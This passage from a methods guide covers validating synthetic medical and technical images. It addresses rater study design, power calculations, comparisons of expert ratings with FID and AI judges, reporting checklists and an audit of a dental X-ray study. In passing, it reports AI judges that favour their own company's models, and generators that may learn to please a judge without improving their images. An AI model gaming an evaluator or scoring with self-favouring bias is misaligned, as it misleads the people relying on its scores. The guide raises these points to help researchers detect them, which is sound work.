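The number of images that a budget allows depends on how long raters spend on each one, and people miss more synthetic images when they are rushed. Kamali and colleagues randomly varied how long people could see a picture. People recognised 72% of the synthetic images with one second of viewing, 77% with five seconds and 82% with 20 seconds. Longer viewing helped most with functional errors, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. The participants were members of the public looking at everyday scenes, but an expert looking for a reversed seal or a broken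 pleural line also needs time to inspect the details.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether synthetic chest X-rays match their labels, "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax", about as often as real ones do. It has 50 hours of radiologists' time. The researchers choose a non-inferiority test, the one-sided version of an equivalence test, because it would not matter if the synthetic images did better. They will accept the synthetic images matching their labels up to 10 percentage points less often than real ones.

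Three radiologists spend two hours each on a pilot with 50 images. That leaves 44 of the 50 hours for eight others, or five and a half hours each: two for training, half an hour for breaks and three for rating. At 70 seconds per image, each can judge 154 images. Fourteen of these are hidden repeats, so each rater gives 140 judgements that count towards the main result, or 1,120 across the panel.

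The researchers now have to decide how many radiologists should judge each image. With *n* images from each source, *R* raters and *k* raters per image, the standard error of the difference between the sources is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{images}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{difference}}}{R}+\frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n\times k}$$

The middle term covers how much the gap between real and synthetic images varies from one radiologist to another. General strictness drops out because everyone judges equal numbers of both. Suppose the standard deviations are 30 points for images, 5 for the difference and 26 for noise. If there is truly no difference between the sources, the approximate power at a one-sided level of 2.5% is:

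| Radiologists per image | Real + synthetic images | Standard error (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (fully crossed) | 70 + 70 | 5.6 | 43% |
| 4 | 140 + 140 | 4.3 | 64% |
| 2 | 280 + 280 | 3.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 560 + 560 | 3.0 | 92% |

Two radiologists per image is the best choice here. One per image has more statistical power, but it doesn't measure how well radiologists agree, and it requires 560 real X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. If the hospital has only 140 of these, it will have to use four radiologists per image or find a larger budget.

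Eight radiologists form 28 pairs. Each pair shares 20 images, ten real and ten synthetic, and half of each kind should show a pneumothorax. Every radiologist belongs to seven pairs and so judges 140 images, plus the repeats. Software assigns the images at random within these limits and shuffles the order for each person. The researchers keep a list of the images assigned to each radiologist so they can count missing answers.

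The 82% power applies to all the images together. For the images that should show a pneumothorax, power is only about 59%, so if the result for those images matters most, the researchers should make them the majority.

Estimates from the pilot can replace the assumed standard deviations, but three radiologists are too few to show reliably how much radiologists differ, so repeating the calculation with a more pessimistic value is sensible. If the standard deviation of the difference is 10 points instead of 5, power falls from 82% to 58%. Sharing the same 1,120 judgements among 16 radiologists would raise it to 73%, but would require another 16 hours of training.

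## Comparing expert ratings with automatic metrics and AI judges

The plan above requires 50 hours of radiologists' time for 560 X-rays. An automatic metric or an AI judge could score the same images in a few hours at little cost, but someone first has to show that its scores can replace the radiologists'.

The experts rate a sample of images blind. The AI judge then gets the same images, questions, anchors and background information, without file names or metadata. Researchers should fix its prompt before they see the results, because trying 20 prompts and reporting the best one overstates agreement. The researchers check whether the judge's scores agree with the experts' ratings of individual images from the same model, and whether the judge and the experts rank the models in the same order.

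Disagreement among experts limits how closely any score can correlate with their ratings. Suppose a single expert's ratings have an ICC of 0.5 and the experts' errors are independent. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of five experts then has a reliability of 0.83. Even a score that captured everything the experts agree on would correlate with that mean at only √0.83, or 0.91. A sixth expert would correlate with it at √(0.5 × 0.83), or 0.65, so an AI judge that reaches 0.70 predicts the mean slightly better than another expert would. Comparing the judge's 0.70 with the correlation between two single experts, which is 0.5, would overstate its advantage, because a mean of five is easier to predict than one person's ratings.

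### Ranking models well and images badly

Suppose an engineer scores four drawings from each of three models from 1 to 5, and a metric scores them from 0 to 100. In these invented results, the engineer's score comes first:

| Model | Drawing 1 | Drawing 2 | Drawing 3 | Drawing 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 70 | 4, 80 | 4, 80 | 3, 90 | 4, 80 |
| B | 4, 60 | 3, 70 | 3, 70 | 2, 80 | 3, 70 |
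| C | 3, 50 | 2, 60 | 2, 60 | 1, 70 | 2, 60 |

The averages agree perfectly, but within each model the worst drawing gets the highest metric score. This could happen if fine detail raises the score. Better models draw more of it, but the busiest drawings from any one model have the most room for mistakes. A manufacturer could use this metric to choose a model, but not to choose the best of four drawings. The correlation across all 12 drawings, 0.14, doesn't show how well the metric works for either purpose.

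*TO-Agents* (2026) reports a milder case with real designs. It uses an AI judge to guide software that shapes mechanical parts. The judge's average scores agreed well with those of human raters, but on individual designs kappa was only 0.12 to 0.16 in one set and −0.11 to 0.02 in another. The judge often gave middling scores to designs that people thought poor.

### FID and detection rates for chest X-rays

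Wang and colleagues measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for the same four groups of synthetic X-rays that their radiologists judged:

| Model and method | FID | Recognised as synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2, image-conditioned | 53.4 | 30.2% |
| Gemini, image-conditioned | 104.8 | 37.8% |
| gpt-image-2, text only | 118.2 | 48.7% |
| Gemini, text only | 143.5 | 63.5% |

The two orders match perfectly, but two unrelated rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24. The correlation is 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to almost 1. Even that interval assumes four independent points, but these come from two models and two methods. The order is the same for pneumothorax alone, but comparisons between diseases do not follow this pattern.

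The baseline, the average FID between random halves of Wang and colleagues' real X-rays, was 43.4 (95% confidence interval 38.2 to 48.8). The best synthetic set scored 53.4, but the real gap is probably wider than ten points because the synthetic comparison used 320 images on each side and the baseline used 160. Larger sets score lower, so a baseline for 320 images would probably be well below 43.

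These results do not show whether the X-rays were diagnostically correct. FID measures only resemblance to real images, as Wang and colleagues warn, and the radiologists judged only whether each image was real or synthetic. The four radiologists also disagreed widely about which images were synthetic, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31 for text-only images and 0.13 for image-conditioned ones, so no score for single images could have matched all of their judgements well.

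Experts can also recognise an image as synthetic even when its content is correct. In *Eyes Tell the Truth*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 16 radiologists diagnose 30 real X-rays and 30 generated by RoentGen, without telling them that some were synthetic. The diagnoses agreed with the original reports for 55% of the real images and 59% of the synthetic ones. About ten days later, the radiologists tried to identify the synthetic images, and their combined vote was right 96.7% of the time. The diagnostic results suggest that the synthetic images showed disease about as well as the real ones, although the paper treats their detectability as a failure to produce clinically accurate images. Another radiologist had removed the least realistic images beforehand, so the result applies only to selected output.

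Switching to medical features does not reliably bring FID closer to expert opinion. The developers of RoentGen preferred a network trained on X-rays, but *M3-Score* cites a comparison of 16 generators across four types of medical imaging in which ImageNet-trained networks gave rankings closer to the experts' than networks trained on medical scans did.

Scores for single images have less support. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) describes a study that compared LPIPS with the diagnostic accuracy of 17 dermatologists on 25 synthetic melanomas. The correlations, from −0.36 to −0.24, were not significant, but with 25 images a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

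### GenExam and MMMG

In *GenExam*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI judge on images where small errors matter. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks across ten subjects, including drawing chemical structures, circuits and sheet music. Each task has a correct reference image and an average of 6.9 yes/no questions, such as whether a molecule has exactly eight carbon atoms. The judge, GPT-5, answers the questions and rates spelling, logical consistency and readability from 0 to 2. The "relaxed" score gives the questions a weight of 70% and the three ratings 10% each. The "strict" score is the share of images with every question right and full marks on all three ratings.

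Five experts rated 250 randomly chosen images from the model GPT-Image-1. They first gave each image an overall score from 1 to 10 and then filled in the same form as the judge. On average, the judge differed from the experts' mean by 0.10 on the questions, which have a scale from 0 to 1. It differed by 0.11 for spelling, 0.28 for logical consistency and 0.20 for readability. The correlations with the experts' overall scores were:

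| Score | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed score, GPT-5 as judge | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Relaxed score, Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Questions only, GPT-5 as judge | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| VQA score | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| CLIP score | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The VQA score is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. Like CLIP, it correlated only weakly with the expert ratings. The AI judges did well on a test that was hard because all 250 images came from the same generator, so differences between generators could not inflate the correlation. In a further test with 500 images from five other generators, correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.89.

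The choice of judge strongly affected accuracy. *GenExam* compared 21 settings, and the share of questions answered correctly ranged from 57%, not far above guessing, to 88.5% for GPT-5 with low reasoning effort. More reasoning raised the cost without improving accuracy. Removing the reference image lowered GPT-5's accuracy to 86.2%.

The judge's accuracy of 88.5% per question is less reassuring for the strict score, which depends on every answer. With an average of 6.9 questions per image, the judge would answer all of them correctly for only about 43% of images if its errors were independent. The true share should be higher because errors probably cluster in difficult images, but anyone who relies on the strict score should validate it separately. *GenExam* gives standard deviations as evidence of the experts' reliability rather than each expert's correlation with the other four, so it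 is also unclear how close 0.84 is to the ceiling.

Luo and colleagues collected more than 1,200 expert ratings for MMMG, their benchmark of explanatory images. The experts viewed shuffled, anonymous images from ten models and scored them from 0 to 10 for clarity, correctness, accuracy and faithfulness. The benchmark's own MMMG-Score had a correlation of 0.876 with the expert scores, compared with 0.701 for an AI judge and 0.215 for a score that predicts how attractive an image looks. FID, for which lower is better, had a correlation of −0.774.

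FID therefore correlated with the experts' ratings slightly more strongly than the AI judge did. This is consistent with CLIP's failure in *GenExam*. FID can only be calculated for a group of images, so its correlation must come from comparing groups. If each of the ten models counts as one data point, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.55 to 0.97 for MMMG-Score, 0.13 to 0.92 for the AI judge and −0.94 to −0.28 for FID. These intervals are too wide to rank the three measures.

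MMMG-Score also relies on an AI model, OpenAI's o3, to check which required parts and relationships appear in the image. Software then lowers the score for clutter. The AI judge with the correlation of 0.701 was also o3, but it used a more general scoring method. This fits the pattern described in earlier sections, that people agree better on concrete questions than on overall impressions.

### Where AI judges disagree with professionals

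In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two panels of five professional designers compare posters, logos and other designs from four image models. They then asked six AI judges to pick the better image in each pair, and tested three scoring models trained on images. Agreement with the designers' majority ranged from 49.9% to 54.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling at 74.1%, the average share of designers who side with the majority. That is too high, because each designer's own vote helps form the majority. Five designers choosing at random would reach 69% on this measure. The panels split three to two on 46.6% of pairs and four to one on 36.1%, and were unanimous on the rest. A designer therefore agrees with the majority of the other four only about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The AI judges were still worse than a designer, but by about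 6 points or more, not 20. A small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, about as good as a designer.

All six AI judges were open-weight models, which also did much worse than GPT-5 in *GenExam*. Closed models have struggled with design as well. *Can Vision Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (2026) tested models including OpenAI's o1 and o3, and the best scored 0.609 on multiple-choice questions. Newer models may do better, but that needs testing.

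*MedGEN-Bench* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a medical AI judge with three clinicians on 1,000 cases, which included written answers as well as generated and edited images. Both used a scale from 1 to 5. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.63 and differed by 0.95 points on average. Agreement was weaker on the questions for which a hospital would most want an expert: whether clinical findings were correct (correlation 0.55, average difference 1.19) and whether content was invented or missing (0.55 and 1.21). The judge also gave higher scores when it had no reference image, by 0.18 points for tasks that combine images and text and 0.14 for image editing.

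AI judges can also misjudge omissions in text. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI judges whose scores correlate with radiologists' scores still miscount errors, especially when several findings are missing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria, and recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion.

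### Biases to test for

Many AI judges favour one position. In *TASTE*, when the two images swapped places, the judges still chose the same side in 44% to 87% of pairs. Researchers should show every pair in both orders and count contradictory answers as ties.

AI judges can also report what they expect to see instead of what an image shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked models to count features in pictures of familiar things, such as animals and logos. The models were always right about the originals but averaged only 17% accuracy on altered versions. A judge with this weakness might report seeing a washer that a pump drawing lacks, because such pumps normally have one. Testing the judge on images with planted errors can reveal this.

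The evidence on whether judges favour their own model's output comes mostly from text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the judges it tested did so, and that they often favoured related models too. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but almost none in older Claude models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down. For images, *Vision Language Models are Biased* found that GPT models had no substantial advantage on pictures made by GPT-4o.

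A high correlation between an AI judge's scores and expert ratings can't rule out favouritism, because adding the same bonus to every image from one model leaves the correlation within that model unchanged. Researchers have to compare how far the judge's scores differ from the experts' for each model. If a judge scores images from its own company's model 0.4 points above the experts and images from a rival's model 0.1 points above, it favours its own company's model by 0.3 points.

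*Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) compared an AI judge with two professional designers in evaluating a system that produces sets of matching designs. The designers had a kappa of 0.893 with each other on whether a set was consistent. The judge had a kappa of 0.885 with them on the items where they agreed, but leaving out the other items made its task easier. The judge also scored one system 9.2 points out of 100 lower than the designers did and another 2.0 points higher, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

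### Can AI judges replace most ratings?

Supporters of AI judges point to cost and consistency. Judging with GPT-5 cost about 2.4 cents per image in *GenExam*. The designers in *TASTE* earned about $90 an hour, so an expert at that rate who spends 70 seconds on an image costs $1.75, excluding training. *DesignTaste* (2026) uses an AI judge with fixed prompts because designers' ratings are costly and subjective, and so that other researchers can repeat the evaluation. AI judges also come close to professionals on some tasks. In *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026), two radiologists compared explanations for patients, including drawings, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.708. The AI judge agreed with them at a kappa of 0.584, which the paper considers good enough for a scalable substitute.

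Critics reply that an average hides failures on the few questions that need an expert. The results from *MedGEN-Bench* support them. An AI judge that matches radiologists on language and layout may still fail to notice that a pleural line is missing. A judge that rates consistently can also be repeating the same mistake.

The evidence supports replacing experts with an AI judge for narrow questions about visible features, but not for clinical findings or professional taste. The judge must first have passed a test on the images being rated, and should preferably have a reference image to compare them with.

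*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a formal test that needs only a modest set of expert ratings, but the same people must rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. Software repeatedly resamples the images, draws several experts' ratings for each, and replaces one of them with the AI's. The AI passes if agreement is not meaningfully lower with its ratings included than among the experts alone. About 100 items are often enough, but not for rare errors. If 5% of drawings have a reversed seal, 100 drawings contain only about five examples. An AI that shares the experts' mistakes would also pass.

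### Using experts to correct the AI judge

Researchers don't have to choose between the two. In prediction-powered inference, experts rate a random sample, the AI judge scores everything, and the sample corrects the judge's bias. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the method to comparisons between translation systems, but it works for image scores too. For an average score, the estimate is

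$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_{\text{checked}}+\lambda\left(\bar F_{\text{unchecked}}-\bar F_{\text{checked}}\right)$$

where *Y* is the expert's score, *F* is the judge's and λ sets how much weight the judge gets. For any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased, even if the judge is badly biased. With *L* checked and *U* unchecked images, the most precise choice is

$$\lambda=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,F)}{(1+L/U)\operatorname{Var}(F)}$$

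Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 pump drawings and an engineer checks 100 of them at random, with these invented results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer passes | 68 | 2 |
| Engineer fails | 14 | 16 |

The judge passes 82% of these drawings and 80% of the other 900, so its scores alone would suggest that about 80% of all the drawings are correct. The engineer's sample alone gives 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 79%. The best λ is 0.65, so the combined estimate is 70% + 0.65 × (80% − 82%), or 68.7%, with an interval from 61% to 76%. This estimate is as precise as one based only on the engineer checking about 148 drawings.

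When images without expert ratings far outnumber those with them, using a judge reduces the number of expert ratings needed by roughly the squared correlation between judge and expert. A correlation of 0.84 reduces it by about 70%, and 0.55 by only about 30%. For comparing two image models on the same prompts, the relevant correlation is between the judge's and the expert's score differences for the two models. Gao and colleagues also provide a permutation test for samples too small for the usual confidence interval.

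The correction fixes the average but doesn't change the judge's verdict on any individual drawing. In the example, 14 of the 82 drawings that the judge passed were wrong and would go into the manual. If every drawing has to be right, the engineer still has to check them all.

The sample must also be random, because the basic formula gives a biased answer if experts rate only the images that the judge is uncertain about. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods assume sampling does not depend on earlier results, and describes extensions that relax this assumption. Each image model needs its own expert sample, since a judge's errors can differ between models.

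### When to check the judge again

A validated score applies to a particular judge, prompt and kind of image. Researchers should repeat the comparison with experts when:

- the company behind the judge releases a new version or withdraws the old one
- they change the prompt, the anchors or the reference images
- they add a generator, or an existing one starts making different errors
- they move to a new subject, such as from chest X-rays to mammograms
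- developers have used the judge's scores to train or select a generator, which may have learned to please the judge without improving the images

Researchers can detect a change in the judge by rerunning it on a fixed set of images with expert scores, which costs almost nothing. This can't show how well the judge scores images from a new generator, because testing that requires new images and expert ratings. Between these checks, experts can rate a small random sample from each new batch. If the judge's average drifts from theirs by more than a margin set in advance, the researchers should stop using its uncorrected scores.

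## Reporting a study and checking a published one

A paper that replaces some expert ratings with an AI judge's scores has more to explain than one that relies on experts alone, and many papers already explain too little. Of the 160 medical studies that Folguera-Profitós and colleagues reviewed in October 2026, only 38 used both human raters and automatic metrics, and 47 did not assess image quality at all. Most of the 50 studies with raters left out important details of their methods. More than 80% of all the studies did not fully report the sample size or variance behind their results, which was one reason the reviewers could not do a meta-analysis. The reviewers had few concerns about how the studies described their generators in 91% of cases, but about statistical reporting in only 16%.

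The review excludes pathology, software that converts one image into another, and any study that did not use the synthetic images to train diagnostic software. It would have excluded Wang and colleagues' X-ray study, because rating was that study's whole purpose. The review's findings therefore apply mainly to papers in which the rating study is a side experiment, and researchers who specialise in rating studies may report them better.

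The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. Two people judged each study in seven areas as of low, some or high concern, and their initial judgements matched only 55.1% of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.322, below "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. They settled their differences by discussion, so another pair might have reached a figure other than 16%. The kappa does not apply to simple counts, such as the 50 studies with raters. Part of the difficulty was that no validated tool exists for judging such studies, so the reviewers had to write their own criteria. *Current evidence of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of dental radiology, adapted a general checklist for the same reason.

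### What existing guidelines cover

That checklist is CLAIM, whose current version has 44 items. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask authors to state how many people labelled the test images, what qualifications and instructions they had, and how much they disagreed. Authors should also justify the size of the test set and say where to find the protocol, software and data. CLAIM is meant for studies in which experts supply the reference labels for an AI model, whereas in a rating study the experts' judgements are the result. It has no item on hiding an image's source from raters, the share of synthetic images or rating scales.

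Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues at the FDA (2025), in *Scorecard for synthetic medical data evaluation*, propose a form to accompany every synthetic dataset. They show synthetic mammograms with several nipples and chest X-rays with misplaced pacemakers that nevertheless did well on FID and similar scores. Yet their form has seven numerical criteria for data quality and only three lines for human evaluation: the study's design and the evaluators' expertise, the results, and examples of failures. The form labels this part "qualitative", which could encourage authors to write a few sentences of praise when they should report a d′ with a confidence interval. The line for failures is worth copying because readers can see from examples how the worst images fail, which they can't learn from an average.

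The best-fitting reporting guideline is Kottner, Audigé and colleagues' *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2011), a 15-item list for studies of agreement. Authors who follow it explain which wider group their raters represent, how they chose the numbers of raters and images, what the raters knew, whether the raters worked independently and how much training they had, and put detailed results online if possible. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* applies the list to a set of test cases and warns that choosing only high-quality cases introduces bias. GRRAS covers only agreement, so authors could complete every item without reporting their prompts, how many images they discarded, or the raters' sensitivity and specificity.

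In *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) describe the literature review that will inform a replacement for GRRAS. They plan to exclude data on the reliability of automated systems, so the new guideline may offer little help with AI judges. *RELICT-NI* (2025) notes that current guidelines focus on AI that makes predictions, and argues that guidelines for generative AI should require a search for copied training images. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues call for a consensus guideline on synthetic images. Until one exists, researchers have to combine several lists and fill the gaps themselves.

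### A checklist for authors and readers

The list below follows the order in which a study is done. Authors can use it before they start, and readers can use it to find what a paper leaves out.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The decision that the study informs, and the exact question to raters | A detection score can't support a claim about correctness |
| Every instruction, scale point and anchor, word for word | A score of 4 means nothing without its anchor |
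| Each generator's version, settings and prompts | Another version may make different errors |
| How many images the researchers generated, discarded and showed, and who chose them | Hand-picked images make a generator look better than it is |
| Where the real images came from, and any search for copies of training images | A copied image passes nearly every rating test |
| The number of images from each source and category | The percentage of correct answers depends on the mix |
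| The reasons for the numbers of images and raters, and any equivalence margin | A small study can miss a large difference |
| The dated analysis plan and later changes to it | Readers can tell planned tests from afterthoughts |
| The raters' specialisms, current work, recruitment, pay and ties to the authors | The results apply only to similar people |
| Training, examples and hints | One hint can greatly improve detection |
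| What raters did not know, and what they guessed | "Blinded" alone doesn't say what was hidden |
| File format, image size, cropping, screen and time limit | Stray clues make detection easier, and small images hide faults |
| The order of images, breaks and hidden repeats | Fatigue can look like a difference between generators |
| Missing answers, "cannot judge" answers and excluded raters | Leaving them out can change the result |
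| Each rater's answers for each source, or the count at each scale point | An average hides leanings and split opinions |
| Confidence intervals that allow for differences between raters and between images | Treating every answer as independent exaggerates certainty |
| Agreement between raters, with the exact coefficient | The same data can give very different coefficients |
| The version, prompt and validation of any AI judge | An AI judge that worked on other images may fail on these |
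| The images and individual ratings | Other researchers can check the analysis and try a better one |

### Fixing the analysis and releasing the ratings

An analysis plan states the main question, the measure used to answer it, the statistical model, the margin and the rules for excluding raters. Researchers can post the plan in a public registry that records the date. They may still change it if they report in the paper what changed and why.

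*Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* (Gerke, Möller and colleagues, 2018) describes what can happen without a plan. A student wanted to compare two ways of examining diseased arteries. Two raters assessed 2,625 stains under the microscope, and a third assessed matching images taken inside the vessels. The student asked for statistical help only after collecting the data. All the stains came from five vessels in three patients, so the standard analysis did not apply. The third rater's results differed from the others', but either the rater or the imaging method could have caused this. Nobody had rated anything twice, so the raters' own inconsistency was also unknown. As far as Gerke and colleagues know, the agreement analysis was never reported. An hour with a statistician at the start might have led to fewer stains, more patients and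 some repeated ratings.

The most useful file to release has one row for each answer. Each row gives codes for the rater and the image, the image's source and prompt, its position in the session, the answer, the rater's confidence and the time taken. With this file, anyone can calculate d′ for each rater or see which images fooled most raters. Readers may recognise the members of a panel of four radiologists from their specialisms and years of experience, so the consent form should mention the release, and the file can leave those details out. If a hospital won't allow researchers to publish its X-rays, they can still publish the synthetic images and the ratings of all the images.

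### An audit of a dental X-ray study

In *CBMNet*, Parathanath and Manimaran (2025) trained software to classify tooth decay on X-rays by the tooth surface it affects. Some types of decay were rarer than others, so they added 449 synthetic X-rays from a GAN to the training set. To test whether these looked real, they sent 11 dental professionals an online form with 50 real and 50 synthetic X-rays in shuffled order. The raters labelled each one real or synthetic and could add a confidence score.

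Their accuracy was 72%, 70%, 64%, 60%, 53%, 53%, 52%, 46%, 44%, 44% and 41%, with a mean of 54.45%. Parathanath and Manimaran conclude that the synthetic images often look much like real ones and could be used in education, training sets and diagnostic training.

The study's strengths are that the raters did not know the source of any image or the share of synthetic ones, half the images were synthetic, and the paper shows each rater's answers for both sources. But the raters differed widely, which the mean does not show. The best rater scored 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 80%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Selecting the best of 11 raters exaggerates that person's ability, but if all 11 had been guessing, the top score would have reached 72% less than once in 10,000 such studies. With an even mix of images, 72% implies a d′ of at least 1.17, not far below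 the 1.31 for Wang and colleagues' radiologists.

The raters who scored 70% and 64% were also significantly better than guessing. The other eight were right 49.1% of the time, although leaving out the top three was bound to lower that figure. One of the eight, who scored 52%, called almost every image real, so that score is weak evidence of whether the person could see a difference.

Whether the group as a whole did better than guessing depends on how one treats the 1,100 answers, of which 599 were correct:

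| Analysis | 95% interval | Better than guessing? | 90% interval | Within 10 points of guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 independent answers | 51.5% to 57.4% | Yes | 52.0% to 56.9% | Yes |
| 11 raters, one score each | 47.2% to 61.7% | Not shown | 48.6% to 60.3% | Narrowly not shown |

The first analysis would support the claims that dental professionals can detect the images and that their accuracy is practically equivalent to guessing, but the second supports neither. The second better indicates how other dental professionals would do, because the scores of these 11 varied about twice as much as they would if everyone had the same ability. But it also treats the 100 images as fixed, so it doesn't show how the raters would do with other images from the same GAN.

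Parathanath and Manimaran discarded vague and distorted synthetic images, but don't say how many they discarded or how they chose the 50 used in the test. The GAN makes square images 512 pixels wide, and the paper doesn't say whether the raters saw the real X-rays in the same format. A difference in shape or sharpness could have helped the best raters tell real from synthetic images. The paper also leaves out the raters' specialisms, experience and any ties to the authors, as well as the results of the confidence scores. It includes a power calculation for the 360 X-rays used to test the software, but doesn't explain why the study used 11 raters and 100 images.

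The claims about education and training need evidence beyond the raters' judgements. The raters did not judge which type of decay an image showed, so a synthetic X-ray with the wrong label could have passed as real. The software classified about 92% of the real test X-rays correctly, but Parathanath and Manimaran report no results for a version trained without synthetic images, so readers can't tell whether those images helped. They also acknowledge that the synthetic images may not perfectly reflect the anatomy of real decay.

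The most useful missing data are the 1,100 individual answers, linked to the images. With them, a reader could check whether the three best raters recognised the same synthetic X-rays, and could fit a model with effects for both raters and images. The next step would be to retest those three raters on new, randomly drawn images, all in the same format. If they scored around 70% again, they would have learned to recognise this GAN's output and not just a peculiarity of the first 100 files.

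If the true average accuracy is 54.45%, it would take about 25 similar raters to show that the average is within 10 percentage points of guessing. Supporting the other claims would require dentists to identify the type of decay in each synthetic image without seeing its label, and the researchers to train the software with and without the synthetic images. Parathanath and Manimaran offer to share the synthetic X-rays on request, so another team could do the check with dentists.

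### Rewriting the conclusions

The first five claims below are about the dental study. The others are about studies from earlier sections, and some of them are stronger than the claims in the original papers.

| Claim | Does the evidence support it? | Defensible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic dental X-rays can pass as real | Yes, for selected images | Dental professionals mistook many of 50 synthetic X-rays for real ones. We had removed distorted images beforehand. |
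| Dental professionals can't tell them from real X-rays | No, some could | Accuracy ranged from 41% to 72%, and three of the 11 raters scored significantly above 50%. |
| On average, they do no better than guessing | Not shown | Average accuracy was 54.5% (95% interval 47% to 62%, allowing for differences between raters). The raters may have been guessing or may have had a modest ability to detect synthetic images. |
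| The X-rays are suitable for teaching | No, nobody tested this | We did not test whether the images show the intended type of decay or whether students learn from them. |
| The synthetic X-rays made the software more accurate | No, there was no comparison | Software trained on real and synthetic X-rays classified about 92% of real test X-rays correctly. We did not measure what the synthetic ones contributed. |
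| Experts can't recognise synthetic eyelid images | No, the test was too small | Two experts were right about 10 and 12 of 20 images. An accuracy of nearly 70% remains possible for both. |
| Gastroenterologists always recognise polyp images from CycleGAN | Only for the images shown | All 32 gastroenterologists recognised all four CycleGAN images. Four images are too few to estimate a rate for the generator. |
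| AI processing improves the quality of brain CT scans | Partly | Readers gave the AI versions higher scores, but often recognised them, which may have influenced the scores. |
| Ratings of figurative images are almost perfectly reliable | Only for the panel's average | The average of 12 raters had an ICC of 0.98. For a single rater, it was 0.78. |
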